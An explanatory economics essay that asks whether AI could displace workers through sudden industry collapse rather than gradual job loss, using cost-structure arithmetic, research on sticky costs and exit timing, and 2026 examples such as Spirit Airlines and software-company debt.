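# Could AI Displace Workers Through Sudden Industry Collapse Rather Than Gradual Job Loss?

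## What an industry collapse is, and how it differs from gradual job loss

An industry collapse is the closure, within a few years, of companies that employed a large share of an industry's workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is more often expected to cause gradual job loss, in which companies that adopt it survive but need fewer people, so they hire less, leave posts empty when someone retires, and occasionally cut a team. In a collapse, the employers close because customers have gone elsewhere and income no longer covers the bills. *Wall Street sees AI’s ‘creative destruction’ coming for entire companies*, a Bloomberg article published by The Star, reported in March 2026 that investors were worrying about closures of this kind. It also reported that most economists thought fears of an AI job apocalypse were overblown.

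For workers, an industry collapse differs from gradual job loss in how much warning they get and how many others are looking for work at the same time. The shutdown of Spirit Airlines, a US low-cost carrier, shows how a sudden closure affects workers, though AI played no part in it. Spirit stopped flying on 2 May 2026 after failing to find a way out of its second bankruptcy. Reuters' *Spirit Airlines shutdown forces thousands of US employees to reset careers* (2026) reports that former employees sued for 60 days of pay and benefits for about 17,000 people, alleging that the airline gave no proper notice. A company lawyer told the court that Spirit gave notice as soon as it could. Other airlines had already done their summer recruiting. The president of the flight attendants' union estimated that, at best, several hundred of Spirit's 3,500 attendants might start at a new airline within four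 or five months. Pilots and attendants hired by another airline lose their seniority and start at the bottom of its pay scale.

Retirement, retraining and ordinary job changes can absorb a loss of a few per cent of an industry's jobs each year, but not the same total loss in a single month. Planners may also see little warning of a closure in the employment figures, because a company in trouble can keep most of its staff until the money runs out.

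### Costs, margins and bankruptcy

Whether a company shrinks or shuts down depends a lot on what kind of costs it has. A translation agency, for example, might employ forty salaried editors, rent an office and pay a pool of freelancers by the word.

A fixed cost does not fall when the company sells less. The agency's rent and the interest on any loan are fixed costs, and so are the editors' salaries, at least for a while. A variable cost, such as the freelancers' pay, rises and falls with the amount sold. Which costs are fixed depends on the period considered. Over a week, almost everything except the freelancers' pay is fixed, but over two years the agency can lay off editors and find a smaller office.

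A sunk cost is money already spent that closing would not recover, such as the cost of the agency's custom software if nobody else wants it. An avoidable cost is one the agency would stop paying if it closed. A fixed cost is not always sunk, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. The agency's rent is fixed, but it becomes avoidable once the lease ends or a bankruptcy court lets the agency out of it. High fixed costs make a drop in sales hurt profit more, but closing would save only the avoidable costs.

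Operating margin is operating profit, before interest and tax, as a share of sales. If the agency sells $10 million of translation a year and has $500,000 left after its operating costs, its margin is 5%. Higher margins and larger cash reserves both help a firm survive longer when sales fall.

A company that cannot pay its debts may enter bankruptcy and either reorganise or liquidate. In a reorganisation, which in the United States usually happens under Chapter 11, the company continues with less debt. In a liquidation, it shuts down and its assets are sold to pay its creditors. Spirit's second bankruptcy ended in liquidation, and its leases on more than 18,000 square feet of Atlanta's airport are due for auction. Bankruptcy filings are therefore a poor measure of closures, because they include companies that keep operating and leave out small businesses whose owners pay their remaining bills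 and close.

### Four events that share one word

People use "collapse" for at least four events: a company fails, an industry's companies fail together, an industry's output shrinks, or its jobs disappear. These events often happen together, but none of them guarantees the rest.

When Spirit failed, one company closed and the airline industry kept operating. Within about a month, five other airlines had expanded their schedules on Spirit's 13 former Atlanta routes. Hurt and Minshew (2026), in *After Spirit exit, other airlines flood into its former Atlanta routes*, counted about 1.46 million extra seats for the rest of the year. Spirit flew about 1.7 million in the same months of 2025, so roughly one in seven of its seats was not replaced. The gap was easy to fill, though, because Spirit had carried only 2.3% of the airport's passengers and had been cutting its schedule there for some time.

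Many oil and gas producers went bankrupt in the same few years, yet US oil output grew. The law firm Haynes Boone, which began tracking North American filings in 2015, counted an average of 39 producers a year up to 2021, with a peak of 70 in 2016 (Haynes Boone, 2022). In the five years to May 2020, 227 producers filed, with combined debt of more than $134 billion (Haynes Boone, 2020). US crude production reached 9.42 million barrels a day in April 2015, according to Oil & Gas 360, and fell for a time as prices dropped. By 2019 it averaged 12.23 million, then a record (EIA, *U.S. crude oil production grew 11% in 2019*, 2020). One reason is that many of these bankruptcies were reorganisations, which allow wells to keep producing. Several producers that filed in 2019, including Halcón Resources, had already been through Chapter 11 in the 2015–16 downturn (Haynes Boone, 2019). The example shows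 that output can grow despite many bankruptcies, but it doesn't show that jobs are safe, because drillers lay off crews when the oil price falls.

Cigarettes are the reverse case, an industry whose output has shrunk for four decades while its main companies prospered. The large manufacturers sold 636.5 billion cigarettes in the United States in 1981 and 173.5 billion in 2022, a fall of 73%, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). Yet the division of Altria that sells Marlboro and other smoked products earned over $11 billion in adjusted operating income in 2025, a margin of 63.4%. Altria's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes this to higher prices and cost control. Few industries can keep raising prices on fewer and fewer customers for so long, and a translation agency whose clients have a cheap AI alternative almost certainly cannot.

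Jobs can also disappear while output holds up. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, tracked US steel plants and found that the industry shed about 75% of its workforce, some 400,000 people, between 1962 and 2005. Shipments fell sharply during that period but by 2005 were back at the level of the early 1960s. The main cause was a new kind of plant, the minimill, which melts scrap in an electric furnace and needs far less scale than the older "integrated" mills that make steel from iron ore. Minimills took over the cheaper products first. The least productive integrated mills closed, and by 2002 those that remained were on average as productive as the minimills. Many steel plants closed, but the closures were spread over decades, and employment fell steadily even while output was recovering in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

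Steel also shows that the speed of job loss doesn't depend only on its route. Across-firm displacement happens when companies that rely on people lose their market to companies that rely on AI (or, in steel's case, when mills with the old technology lose it to mills with the new one). It can be slow. Within-firm displacement happens when companies survive but use fewer people, and it can be very fast. Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, announced in February 2026 that it would cut almost half its staff in a bet on AI, and The Star reported that its shares then rose more than 15%. The cuts were as sudden as a closure for the people who lost their jobs, but they were within-firm displacement and not a collapse.

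### Measuring abruptness

"Sudden" needs a number if anyone is to compare industries. A simple one is the share of an industry's total job loss that falls in its worst two years. If $E_t$ is employment in year $t$, the measure is

$$\frac{\max_t\,(E_t - E_{t+2})}{E_{\text{peak}} - E_{\text{end}}}$$

Suppose an industry loses 60,000 jobs over ten years. If it loses 6,000 every year, the worst two years account for 20% of the loss. If it loses 2,000 a year for eight years and then 44,000 in the last two, the worst two years account for 73%. The second pattern would overwhelm a retraining scheme built for the first.

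The measure can be tried on cigarettes, though the data cover sales and not jobs. The steepest two-year drop in the FTC table runs from 1997 to 1999, on either side of the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states. Sales fell by 67.3 billion cigarettes, or 14.5% of the whole decline from 1981 to 2022. A perfectly even decline would have put about 5% in any two years, so this one was uneven but nowhere near a collapse. The series also suggests why a two-year measure works better than a one-year measure. Sales dropped by 45 billion in 1993 and regained 28.8 billion the year after, and a one-year measure would treat that mostly temporary drop as a real loss.

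The measure depends on the length of the decline, so it should be reported with the figure that an even decline would produce (20% over ten years, 5% over forty). The size of the loss must be reported too, because an industry that lost only 1% of its jobs, all in one winter, would score 100%. Nobody can compute the measure until the decline ends, so no industry that AI is now changing can have a final score yet.

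A high score also doesn't show how the jobs were lost. Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, argued in a 2025 guest post for VentureBeat that AI's effect on jobs would follow Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "gradually, then suddenly", with a recession as the trigger. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), by Greg Rosalsky, cites research on past recessions suggesting that downturns speed up automation. Both describe employers that automate quickly, most of which could survive. To count as an industry collapse, job loss must have a high score and come mostly from companies closing.

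### The argument for sudden collapse, in five premises

The case that AI could bring about such collapses is a chain, and it is easier to judge with the links apart.

1. AI takes sales from existing companies or forces their prices down. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg that the businesses at risk in the short term include customer support, back-office services, legal and financial analysis, and coding. The premise fails where clients want a person to answer for the work, or where existing companies adopt AI early and keep their customers. Share prices are weak evidence for it. IBM's shares had their steepest fall in a quarter of a century in early 2026, after the AI company Anthropic said its tool could modernise programs in Cobol, an old programming language that runs on IBM machines. They soon recovered most of the loss.

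2. Those companies' costs fall more slowly than their revenue. This holds for the agency's forty editors and its lease. It does not hold for an agency that consists of two founders and a list of freelancers, which can halve in size in a month without losing money. AI may also cut the costs of the companies it threatens, and if it cuts them as fast as prices fall, there is no gap.

3. Margins and reserves are too thin to absorb the gap. Altria's 63.4% is an extreme example of a margin that is not.

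4. The companies close instead of shrinking or reorganising. Many oil producers reorganised, some of them twice. Spirit is a warning against too much comfort here, since it had already been through one bankruptcy when it entered the one that ended it.

5. Many companies reach that point close together, and rivals or new companies do not absorb the workers. This is really two claims. Companies that sell similar services to similar clients may well meet the same AI product in the same year, and Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, warned in the Bloomberg article that failures can spread through lenders if the companies had borrowed heavily. As for the workers, Spirit's rivals replaced its seats much faster than they could take on its people. The flight attendants' union told Reuters that some major airlines had gone from training about 100 recruits a week to about 30 every other week. Airlines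 at least need crew for every plane. A rival that wins its customers with AI may need hardly anyone.

A full collapse needs all five premises to hold, and any one can fail while the other four hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true of some industry, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. They are not independent, because a steep, quick fall in prices makes the second, third and fifth premises all more likely. The real figure for a badly exposed industry could therefore be much higher than a third, while for an industry with high margins or flexible costs it could be close to zero.

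In the gradual view, AI reaches companies at different times, and most of them cut their own costs with the same tools that threaten them. Jobs disappear over ten or twenty years, mainly because companies leave positions unfilled, though some companies close and losses are worse during recessions. Supporters of this view only need to show that, in most industries, at least one of the five premises of the collapse argument is false.

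## How a small fall in sales can erase a company's profit

The translation agency has a 5% margin, so losing 5% of its sales through lower prices would erase its profit. If it instead loses 5% of its jobs and charges the old price for the rest, it keeps some profit because it no longer pays freelancers for the lost jobs. The amount depends on the size of its freelance bill, so it can differ widely between companies with the same margin.

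### The break-even fall

Let $S$ be a company's yearly sales, $V$ its variable costs, $F$ its fixed costs and $P = S - V - F$ its profit. If volume falls by a fraction $x$ while prices hold, sales and variable costs both shrink by $x$ and fixed costs stay put. Profit becomes

$$(1-x)(S-V) - F = P - x(S-V)$$

which reaches zero when

$$x = \frac{P}{S-V}$$

This is the break-even fall. Accountants call it the margin of safety.

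Companies with the same profit margin can withstand different falls in sales. Suppose companies A and B each have sales of 100 and a profit of 8. A does its work with salaried staff, so its variable costs are 30 and its fixed costs are 62. B sends most of its work to freelancers, so its variable costs are 70 and its fixed costs are 22. A fall in sales of 11.4% (8/70) would wipe out A's profit, while it would take a fall of 26.7% (8/30) to wipe out B's.

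Operating leverage is the percentage change in profit caused by a 1% change in sales volume, and it equals 1 divided by the break-even fall. A 1% fall in volume cuts A's profit by 0.7, or 8.75%, and B's by 0.3, or 3.75%. Leverage grows as profit shrinks. Once A has lost 6% of its volume, its profit is 3.8, and losing another 1% of the remaining volume cuts that profit by about 17%. Companies accept this risk because high leverage also makes profit rise faster when sales grow. If volume grows by 10%, A's profit rises to 15 and B's to only 11.

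Interest is a fixed cost, so a company with debt loses its profit after a smaller fall in sales. If A pays interest of 5 a year, its profit drops to 3, and a fall in sales of 3/70, or 4.3%, would erase it. With the same interest, B would lose its profit after a 10% fall.

Unlike a loss of work, a price cut saves the company nothing, because it still does the same amount of work. An 8% price cut takes 8 from each company and erases its operating profit, and B's freelancers don't protect it. A cheap AI rival is likely to cause both kinds of loss, since some clients leave and others stay but ask for a discount. If prices fall by 4%, losing 6.1% of its volume as well would erase A's operating profit, while B's would be gone after a 15.4% loss.

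Now suppose prices hold and each company loses 3 points of volume a year, meaning 3% of what it sold at the start.

| Year | Volume | A's operating profit | A's profit after interest of 5 | B's operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 97 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 94 | 3.8 | −1.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 91 | 1.7 | −3.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 88 | −0.4 | −5.4 | 4.4 |

Without debt, A's profit ends in the fourth year. With the interest it ends in the second. B, without debt, lasts until the ninth. The customers leave at the same steady rate in every case. (A company doesn't close on the day its profit reaches zero, and when its debts fall due can matter as much as the loss itself.)

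### Why costs lag behind sales

The example assumes A cannot cut its 62 of fixed costs, which is too pessimistic. Real companies cut fixed costs when they lose customers, but usually late and by less than they lost in sales.

Part of the delay comes from minimum staffing. Suppose the agency's forty editors cover twelve language pairs, with three or four editors on each. A pair with three editors has to lose a third of its work before the agency can dismiss one of them, so if work falls by 10% in every pair, the payroll stays the same. The rent on an office for sixty people also stays the same when only forty-five come in. Dismissals cost money up front too. If A owes dismissed staff six months' pay, then to save 6 a year in salaries it has to pay 3 immediately, which is its entire yearly profit after interest.

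Companies also hesitate to dismiss people whom they paid to recruit and train. Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016) reprints a 1962 passage in which the economist Walter Oi called labour a "quasi-fixed factor", because wages vary with the work done but hiring and training are an investment. Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, explained that a company hires someone only if it expects the person's output to cover the wage plus a yearly share of the hiring and training costs. Once it has paid those costs, it cannot recover them, so it keeps the person as long as the output covers the wage alone. Suppose an editor earns $60,000, and her recruitment and training work out at $10,000 a year. The agency will want to hire her only if it expects her to bring in at least $70,000 a year. Once she is trained, the value of her work can fall from $70,000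 by a seventh before the agency gains anything by letting her go.

This protects staff in a mild downturn but reduces the company's margin. Oi thought the effect was limited because only large firms, with a thousand or more employees, invest much in skills that are useful to a single employer. Small firms, he argued, hire people with general skills and adapt more easily. His model of a large firm is essentially an assembly line, so the size cut-off may not apply to office work. A sixty-person agency that has spent years teaching its editors one client's terminology, for example, would lose that investment by dismissing them. Still, if Oi was broadly right, small service companies should cut costs faster than large ones.

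### How slowly costs fall in practice

Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs “Sticky”?*, measured the lag in the accounts of 7,629 companies from 1979 to 1998. They studied overhead, which includes the costs of sales staff and head office and averaged about 26% of sales. Comparing yearly changes, they found that overhead rose by 0.55% when sales rose by 1%, but fell by only 0.35% when sales fell by 1%. They called such costs "sticky" and attributed the pattern to managers waiting to see whether a drop is temporary, since keeping idle staff for a while can be cheaper than dismissing people and rehiring later.

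In the same data, a fall big enough to erase Company A's profit is not unusual. Sales fell in 27% of all company-years, and the median fall was 11%, almost exactly the fall at which A breaks even. These figures are for revenue, so they mix lost volume with lower prices.

Overhead adjusts more fully to a fall in sales over longer periods. Anderson and colleagues found that a 1% fall in sales reduced overhead by 0.52% over two-year periods. Over four-year periods it reduced overhead by 0.71%, close to the 0.74% increase when sales rose by 1%. Costs were also less sticky in a second straight year of falling sales, when managers had more reason to think the customers were not coming back.

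If all of Company A's fixed costs of 62 are overhead that falls at these rates, and inflation is ignored, its break-even fall in sales within a single year is about 17% instead of 11.4%. Given four years to adjust, it could lose roughly a third of its volume before its profit ran out. The indebted version of A, losing 3 points a year, would run out of profit in about the fourth year instead of the second. So the simple formula greatly overstates the danger of a slow loss of customers, but only slightly overstates the danger of a fast one. The four-year figure probably makes companies in real trouble look safer than they are, because it comes only from companies that lasted for the whole comparison and leaves out those that cut too slowly and closed.

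Later research supports the main finding but not all of the details. Alcouffe, Maurice and Mishra (2025), in *Revisiting cost stickiness*, pooled 122 studies from 85 papers and found that labour, operating and overhead costs are sticky, while the cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what a company sells, is not. They also confirmed that stickiness weakens after consecutive falls in sales. Anderson and colleagues had found stickier costs at companies with more employees per dollar of sales, but the pooled studies show no significant effect of that kind.

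Most of this research covers large listed companies, but many of the businesses that AI threatens are small. *The dynamics of cost behavior* (Dalla Via, 2024) applies the 2003 test to private Italian companies from 1998 to 2022. Their overhead was significantly less sticky than that of large public companies, as Oi's argument would suggest. Their labour and rent costs were still sticky, but their purchases were not. An earlier study by Dalla Via and Perego, using Italian data for 1999 to 2008, found that labour was the only sticky cost in small and medium-sized companies. Sticky labour costs would still hurt profits at an agency or a call centre, where salaries are most of the costs. The results also suggest that Company B's spending on freelancers, which counts as a purchase, would fall with sales much as the example assumes.

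Researchers also dispute what the standard test measures. *Cost Structure and Sticky Costs* (2014) showed that ordinary fixed costs can distort it. If a company's overhead is 50 in fixed costs plus 50 that moves in proportion to sales, a 20% rise in sales takes overhead to 110 and a 20% fall takes it to 90. No manager has delayed cutting costs, yet the logarithmic formula that Anderson and colleagues used gives a response of 0.52% for each 1% rise in sales and 0.47% for each 1% fall. After adjusting for fixed costs, the paper found that the results were unstable across different parts of the sample.

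This weakens the claim that managers choose to hold on to costs, but not the claim that costs lag revenue, because a cost that can't fall hurts profit as much as one that a manager decides to keep. The difference mainly affects how quickly a company can cut its costs. Managers who realise that their customers have gone for good can decide to cut staff, but they have to keep paying for a lease with three years to run.

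### When AI cuts the fixed costs too

These companies all lost sales for ordinary reasons, not because of AI. AI can cut a company's costs as well as its sales, which is the strongest objection to the premise that costs fall more slowly than revenue.

Suppose Company A uses AI to cut its fixed costs by 10, to 52. If nothing else changes, its profit rises from 8 to 18. But its rivals do the same, and competition cuts prices by 10%. A now has sales of 90, variable costs of 30 and fixed costs of 52, so it earns 8 again. An otherwise identical company that did not adopt AI still has fixed costs of 62, so it loses 2.

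AI may also turn fixed costs into variable ones. Suppose A replaces salaries of 20 with an AI service that costs 10 and charges per job. Total costs fall by the same 10, but less of the remaining costs are fixed.

| | Before AI | Did not adopt | Adopted, fixed costs down by 10 | Adopted, pays for AI by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Variable costs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
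| Fixed costs | 62 | 62 | 52 | 42 |
| Profit | 8 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Break-even fall | 11.4% | already past it | 13.3% | 16.0% |

Both companies that adopt AI end up with the profit they had before and can survive a larger loss of volume, but the company that did not adopt is worse off than if nobody had. Non-adopters lose money once prices have fallen by more than 8%, and adopters once prices have fallen by more than 18%. If prices settle between those levels, the industry loses only the companies that were slower to adopt. If a new competitor with hardly any staff can sell profitably at a price of 70, adopting AI only delays the problem.

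If prices fall by 10% this year and the savings don't arrive until next year, the adopter loses 2 in the meantime, or 7 if it pays interest of 5. Severance pay adds to the loss.

The savings also have to be real, and so far they look small. A survey covered in FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit. About 6% counted as high performers, a group defined partly by AI accounting for at least 5% of operating profit. For Company A, 5% of operating profit is 0.4, far below the 10 in the example. The survey may understate savings, though, because an adopter that put its whole saving into lower prices would still earn 8 and might report no effect. About 20% of respondents said that the running costs of AI limited how much they used it.

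AI also does not always shrink the payroll, where the fixed costs are. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower found that companies there were mostly redesigning jobs and seldom cutting staff. A company whose staff produce more for the same salaries still has fixed costs of 62, and gains only if it can sell the extra work. *AI adoption and labor cost stickiness*, a study of Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2020, estimated adoption from the text of annual reports and found that adoption made labour costs stickier, which counts against the reply. This is possibly because the remaining staff are more specialised and harder to replace. Nearly all of that period predates AI that can write a usable report or program, so the result may not hold for today's tools.

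### Who keeps the saving

If A is the only adopter, it can keep its price at 100 and earn 18. If it cuts the price to 92, the point at which its rivals earn nothing, it needs about 13% more volume to earn the same 18. The cut is worth making only if the lower price wins that many customers. It probably does in a market where clients compare quotes and can switch within a week, but once one company cuts its price the others have to follow, and the saving goes to the customers.

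A company is more likely to keep the money it saves with AI if its contracts fix prices for several years, if switching is expensive for its clients, or if clients are paying for someone to take responsibility for the result. It is also more likely to keep the savings if AI spreads slowly through the industry, because prices can't stay below the costs of companies without AI while customers still need those companies. This protection may be weaker with AI than with earlier machinery, because a steel mill has to build capacity before it can take a rival's customers, while a company that rents AI by the job can often take on more work quickly.

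There is little direct evidence on prices. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a study of euro area companies in which intensive users of AI expected their selling prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did, the opposite of what a price war would produce. These companies may sell something better or have more power over their customers, and the finding concerns expected prices, not prices they have charged. The study also found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users, so a more likely explanation is that most companies do not yet have much of a saving to pass on.

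## When a losing company closes: sunk costs, debt and recessions

A company can keep trading for years after it stops making a profit. The textbook rule is that it should stay open as long as its revenue covers the costs it would avoid by closing, and that sunk costs shouldn't affect the decision.

Company A loses its profit when its volume falls by 11.4%. If its fixed costs of 62 are all salaries and bills that would end with the business, its only reason to continue past that point is the hope that customers return. But suppose 12 of the 62 is rent on a lease it can't get out of, and 10 is depreciation, an accounting charge for equipment it bought years ago. Closing would then save only 40 of fixed costs, so A should keep going until it has lost 43% of its volume.

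The lease also affects when A closes. Suppose A has lost 30% of its volume when the lease comes up for renewal. Until then, A owed the rent whether or not it closed, so staying open was cheaper. Once A can refuse to renew, the exit point moves back to a 26% fall in volume, so A closes. All its staff lose their jobs at once, after years of slowly falling sales.

The gap between losing money and closing is widest where most of the cost is sunk. Company C sells software. It has sales of 100 and a profit of 8, like A, but variable costs of only 10, and 50 of its 82 in fixed costs is depreciation on a program it has already written. C loses its profit after a 9% fall in volume, yet it should not close until it has lost 64%. (A real C would have to keep updating the program, so less of its cost would be sunk.)

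### Waiting for customers to return, or for rivals to leave

Owners often have good reason to wait even longer. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), Avinash Dixit calculated how large a loss a company should accept before leaving a market. In his model, the price of the company's product moves at random, and a company that leaves must pay the entry cost again to return. Staying open therefore lets it profit from a recovery without paying that cost again. In his main example, running the business costs 1 a year, entering it costs 4, the interest rate is 2.5% and the price typically moves by 10% a year. The company should stay until the price drops to about 0.77, 23% below its running costs.

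The price in that example has no trend. If the owner expects it to fall by 5% a year on average, the same equations put the exit point at about 0.91. A translation agency that believes it has lost its clients to AI for good therefore has much less reason to wait than a shipping company in a bad year. It has more reason to wait if it thinks clients might come back after a few bad machine translations.

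Waiting may also cause companies to close at around the same time. If a dozen owners are all holding on in case clients return, one piece of news, such as a large client moving all its work to AI and being happy with the result, could lead most of them to give up hope at once. This is a guess, because Dixit's model covers only a single company.

Owners in a shrinking market also wait for each other to close, because whoever remains can charge more. In *Exit*, Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff (1985) model two rivals that have equal costs per unit of capacity and must either run at full size or close, and find that the larger one closes first. Suppose the rivals have capacities of 60 and 30. As demand shrinks, the market becomes too small to support the larger company even on its own, and later too small to support the smaller one. The smaller company will accept some losses just before the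 first date, because after it the smaller company will have the market to itself for a while. The larger company knows this, so it gains nothing by staying open through those last months. The same reasoning then applies to the months before those, and so on back, so the larger company leaves as soon as the two start losing money with both open.

For workers this is the worst order, since the biggest employer closes first. But the result depends on companies being unable to shrink. In a 1990 follow-up, *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff model companies that can cut capacity gradually. The larger company shrinks to the size of the smaller one, and then both shrink together. Marvin Lieberman found in a 1990 study of declining chemical products that small producers were more likely to leave. The 1985 model suits a blast furnace, but a translation agency can dismiss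 one editor at a time, so the 1990 model, in which jobs disappear gradually, probably suits it better.

### When lenders decide

None of these owners has any debt. A company with debt can cover all its avoidable costs and still fail, because it also has to pay interest and eventually repay the loan.

Lenders watch interest cover, which is operating profit divided by interest. Company A has an operating profit of 8 and interest of 5, so its cover is 1.6. If it loses 3 points of volume a year, its cover falls to about 1.2 after one year and below 0.8 after two. Loans often have conditions, called covenants, such as a minimum level of cover. If the minimum were 1.25, A would break the covenant in the first year, while it was still making money.

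Breaking a loan covenant seldom kills a company. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that defaults in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, rose from 0.8% to 1.5% of outstanding loans in the third quarter of 2026. Broken covenants accounted for about 98% of the increase. In *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026), one of the bank's managing directors said that lenders often waive such a breach or change the loan. Small borrowers are much more fragile, according to the same data. Among companies with yearly earnings of $10 million to $20 million before interest, tax and depreciation, 18% have lost more than a quarter of those earnings since they took out the loan.

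The refinancing date is harder to negotiate away. Many company loans require little repayment until a date known years in advance, when the whole sum falls due and the company has to borrow again. At 9%, A's interest of 5 implies a debt of about 56. If lenders want 13% when that debt falls due, A's interest rises to 7.2 and its interest cover drops to 1.1, even if it has lost no customers. A 1.1% fall in volume would then wipe out the profit left after interest. If nobody will lend, A has to find 56, about seven times its yearly operating profit.

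When a company fails to pay its debts, it goes into bankruptcy or its lenders take control, but it may still stay open. The lenders apply the same shutdown rule, leaving out interest. If revenue covers the avoidable costs, and the business is worth more running than its assets would fetch at auction, the lenders are better off writing off some debt and keeping it open. An oil producer has already paid for its wells, which is one reason so many oil producers reorganised. By contrast, an airline can avoid nearly all of its fuel, crew and aircraft leasing costs by closing. So fixed costs hurt profits early, but they hasten closure only when closing would avoid them or when the company owes them to lenders.

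This makes the fourth premise of the collapse argument, that companies close instead of shrinking or reorganising, most plausible for businesses whose main asset is their staff. If an indebted translation agency fails because its clients have moved to AI, its lenders are left with a payroll and a list of former clients, whereas the lenders of a failed software company get a program that costs little to keep running.

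### Software companies in 2026

Software is the largest current test of these ideas, because the industry has high sunk costs, some of its companies carry heavy debt, and investors have worried all year that AI will make its products worthless.

Investors feared that businesses might use tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code to write their own replacements for the software they rent, and that companies charging for each user would sell fewer subscriptions if AI reduced the number of office workers (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). The selling began when Anthropic launched new add-ons for its office assistant, Claude Cowork. *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Pignataro, 2026) puts the loss in market value between 28 January and 13 February at more than $2 trillion. Stocks fell again on 23 February, after the small research firm Citrini published a fictional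 account of an AI-driven financial crisis in 2028. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the industry's name for renting out programs by subscription.

The S&P 500 software index fell by more than 26% from late January to its low in April, then recovered. Sunil reports that on 6 October it was at its highest since November 2025, and that analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. The recovery did not last. In late October ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows, gave a cautious forecast and its shares fell by 19%. On 17 November Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customer relationships, lost 9.45% in a day without announcing anything. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) suggests that a run of technology outages had made investors nervous about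 AI misuse, and that fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's flotation. By 20 November ServiceNow was down 42.8% for the year.

These share prices are volatile and sometimes move for reasons unrelated to sales, so they are a poor guide to whether the companies will fail. Lenders are also repaid before shareholders, so a company's shares can halve while its loans remain sound. The rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating in early November, but the new grade was still an A, and S&P cited acquisitions and payments to shareholders as its reasons.

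### How hard it is for customers to leave

The main argument against a software collapse is that customers can't easily drop the systems they run on. Pignataro, who founded the financial software group ION and so has an interest in the answer, thinks investors confused a task with the system around it. An AI agent may be able to write a task tracker, but a large company's tracker also records who may approve what, supplies data for its reports and shapes how departments deal with each other. Replacing it means changing the organisation, which he expects to take years or decades. Henriques (2026) argues similarly in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that any AI agent working on a sale needs the customer histories Salesforce already holds for its clients.

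Pignataro concedes that simple products such as document generators and basic customer databases are exposed, and that new companies and small teams are already building their own tools. The larger gap in the argument is that high switching costs stop a client from leaving but not from buying less. A client that keeps Salesforce and halves its sales force needs half the subscriptions. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks this is where the danger lies. In *Software Lending Is Concentrated Where AI Hits Hardest* (2026), he puts loans to application software companies, which mostly charge by the user, at $146 billion, with most of them rated B- or lower, at least six steps below the lowest grade that cautious investors normally buy. Companies that sell computing infrastructure, data tools or security earn more as AI use grows.

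So far customers have not left or cut back enough to show in the sector's earnings. Sunil quotes Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, who expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres will make AI coding a bigger threat.

### The loans due in 2028 and 2029

Between 2020 and 2022, when interest rates were low, private-equity funds bought many software companies with borrowed money. Lenders liked the companies' steady subscription income and the high cost of switching (Vukelj, 2026, *Private Credit*). Many of the loans ran for seven years with little repayment along the way, so they fall due in 2028 and 2029. *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the amount at about $65 billion, roughly $45 billion of it rated B- or lower. The true total may be higher. *Riskkapitalets skuldmur* (Colliander,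 2026) reports that $300 billion of loans to private-equity-backed companies fall due in those two years, a third of it in software, or about $100 billion. The two estimates may define software differently.

The yield on these loans, the return an investor would earn by buying them at today's price, rose from about 9% early in the year to above 13% in November. It had reached 12% by March, according to Apollo's *Yields on software loans* (2026). The yield on risky company loans as a whole stayed below 10%. A loan's price can fall without changing its terms, so the borrowers are not paying 13% now, but the yield is a rough guide to what a new loan would cost. If the whole $65 billion had to be refinanced at 13% instead of 9%, the companies would pay an extra $2.6 billion a year, mostly borne by the weakest. Most of this debt also has a floating rate, so the US Federal Reserve's September rate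 rise, its first since 2023, has already raised the companies' interest payments.

The rating agency Fitch found that 6.3% of private-credit borrowers defaulted in the 12 months to August 2026, a record. Software had the lowest rate of any major sector at 0.6%, down from 1.2% in July and 2.0% a year earlier (Noto, 2026, *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*). Healthcare and industrial companies were at 9.9%. If AI were already taking software companies' customers on a large scale, their default rate should not have fallen during the months when investors were most alarmed.

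There are two reasons to discount the 0.6%, though. Fitch files some software companies under the market they serve, as The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026) points out, so a failing maker of hospital software may count as healthcare. More importantly, a company that can pay its interest will not default over a loan due in 2028 until 2028 is close, so we would expect a low default rate in 2026 whether or not such companies will be able to refinance. I would take the figure as decent evidence that customers are still paying, but as almost no evidence about refinancing.

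Lenders have mostly responded by giving borrowers more time to repay. Vukelj found that private-credit deals for software companies this year were typically refinancings and extensions by existing lenders, and that new lenders were hard to attract. Sophos extended $1.66 billion and €450 million of loans after talks about a new private loan fell through, and Proofpoint extended $4.3 billion. Both sell cybersecurity, which AI is helping, so their extensions are weak evidence that companies that charge by the user could get them too. The credit-research company Octus reports that strong software borrowers pay 0.5 to 1 percentage point more than before, while one banker said that for some riskier borrowers no interest rate would justify the deal.

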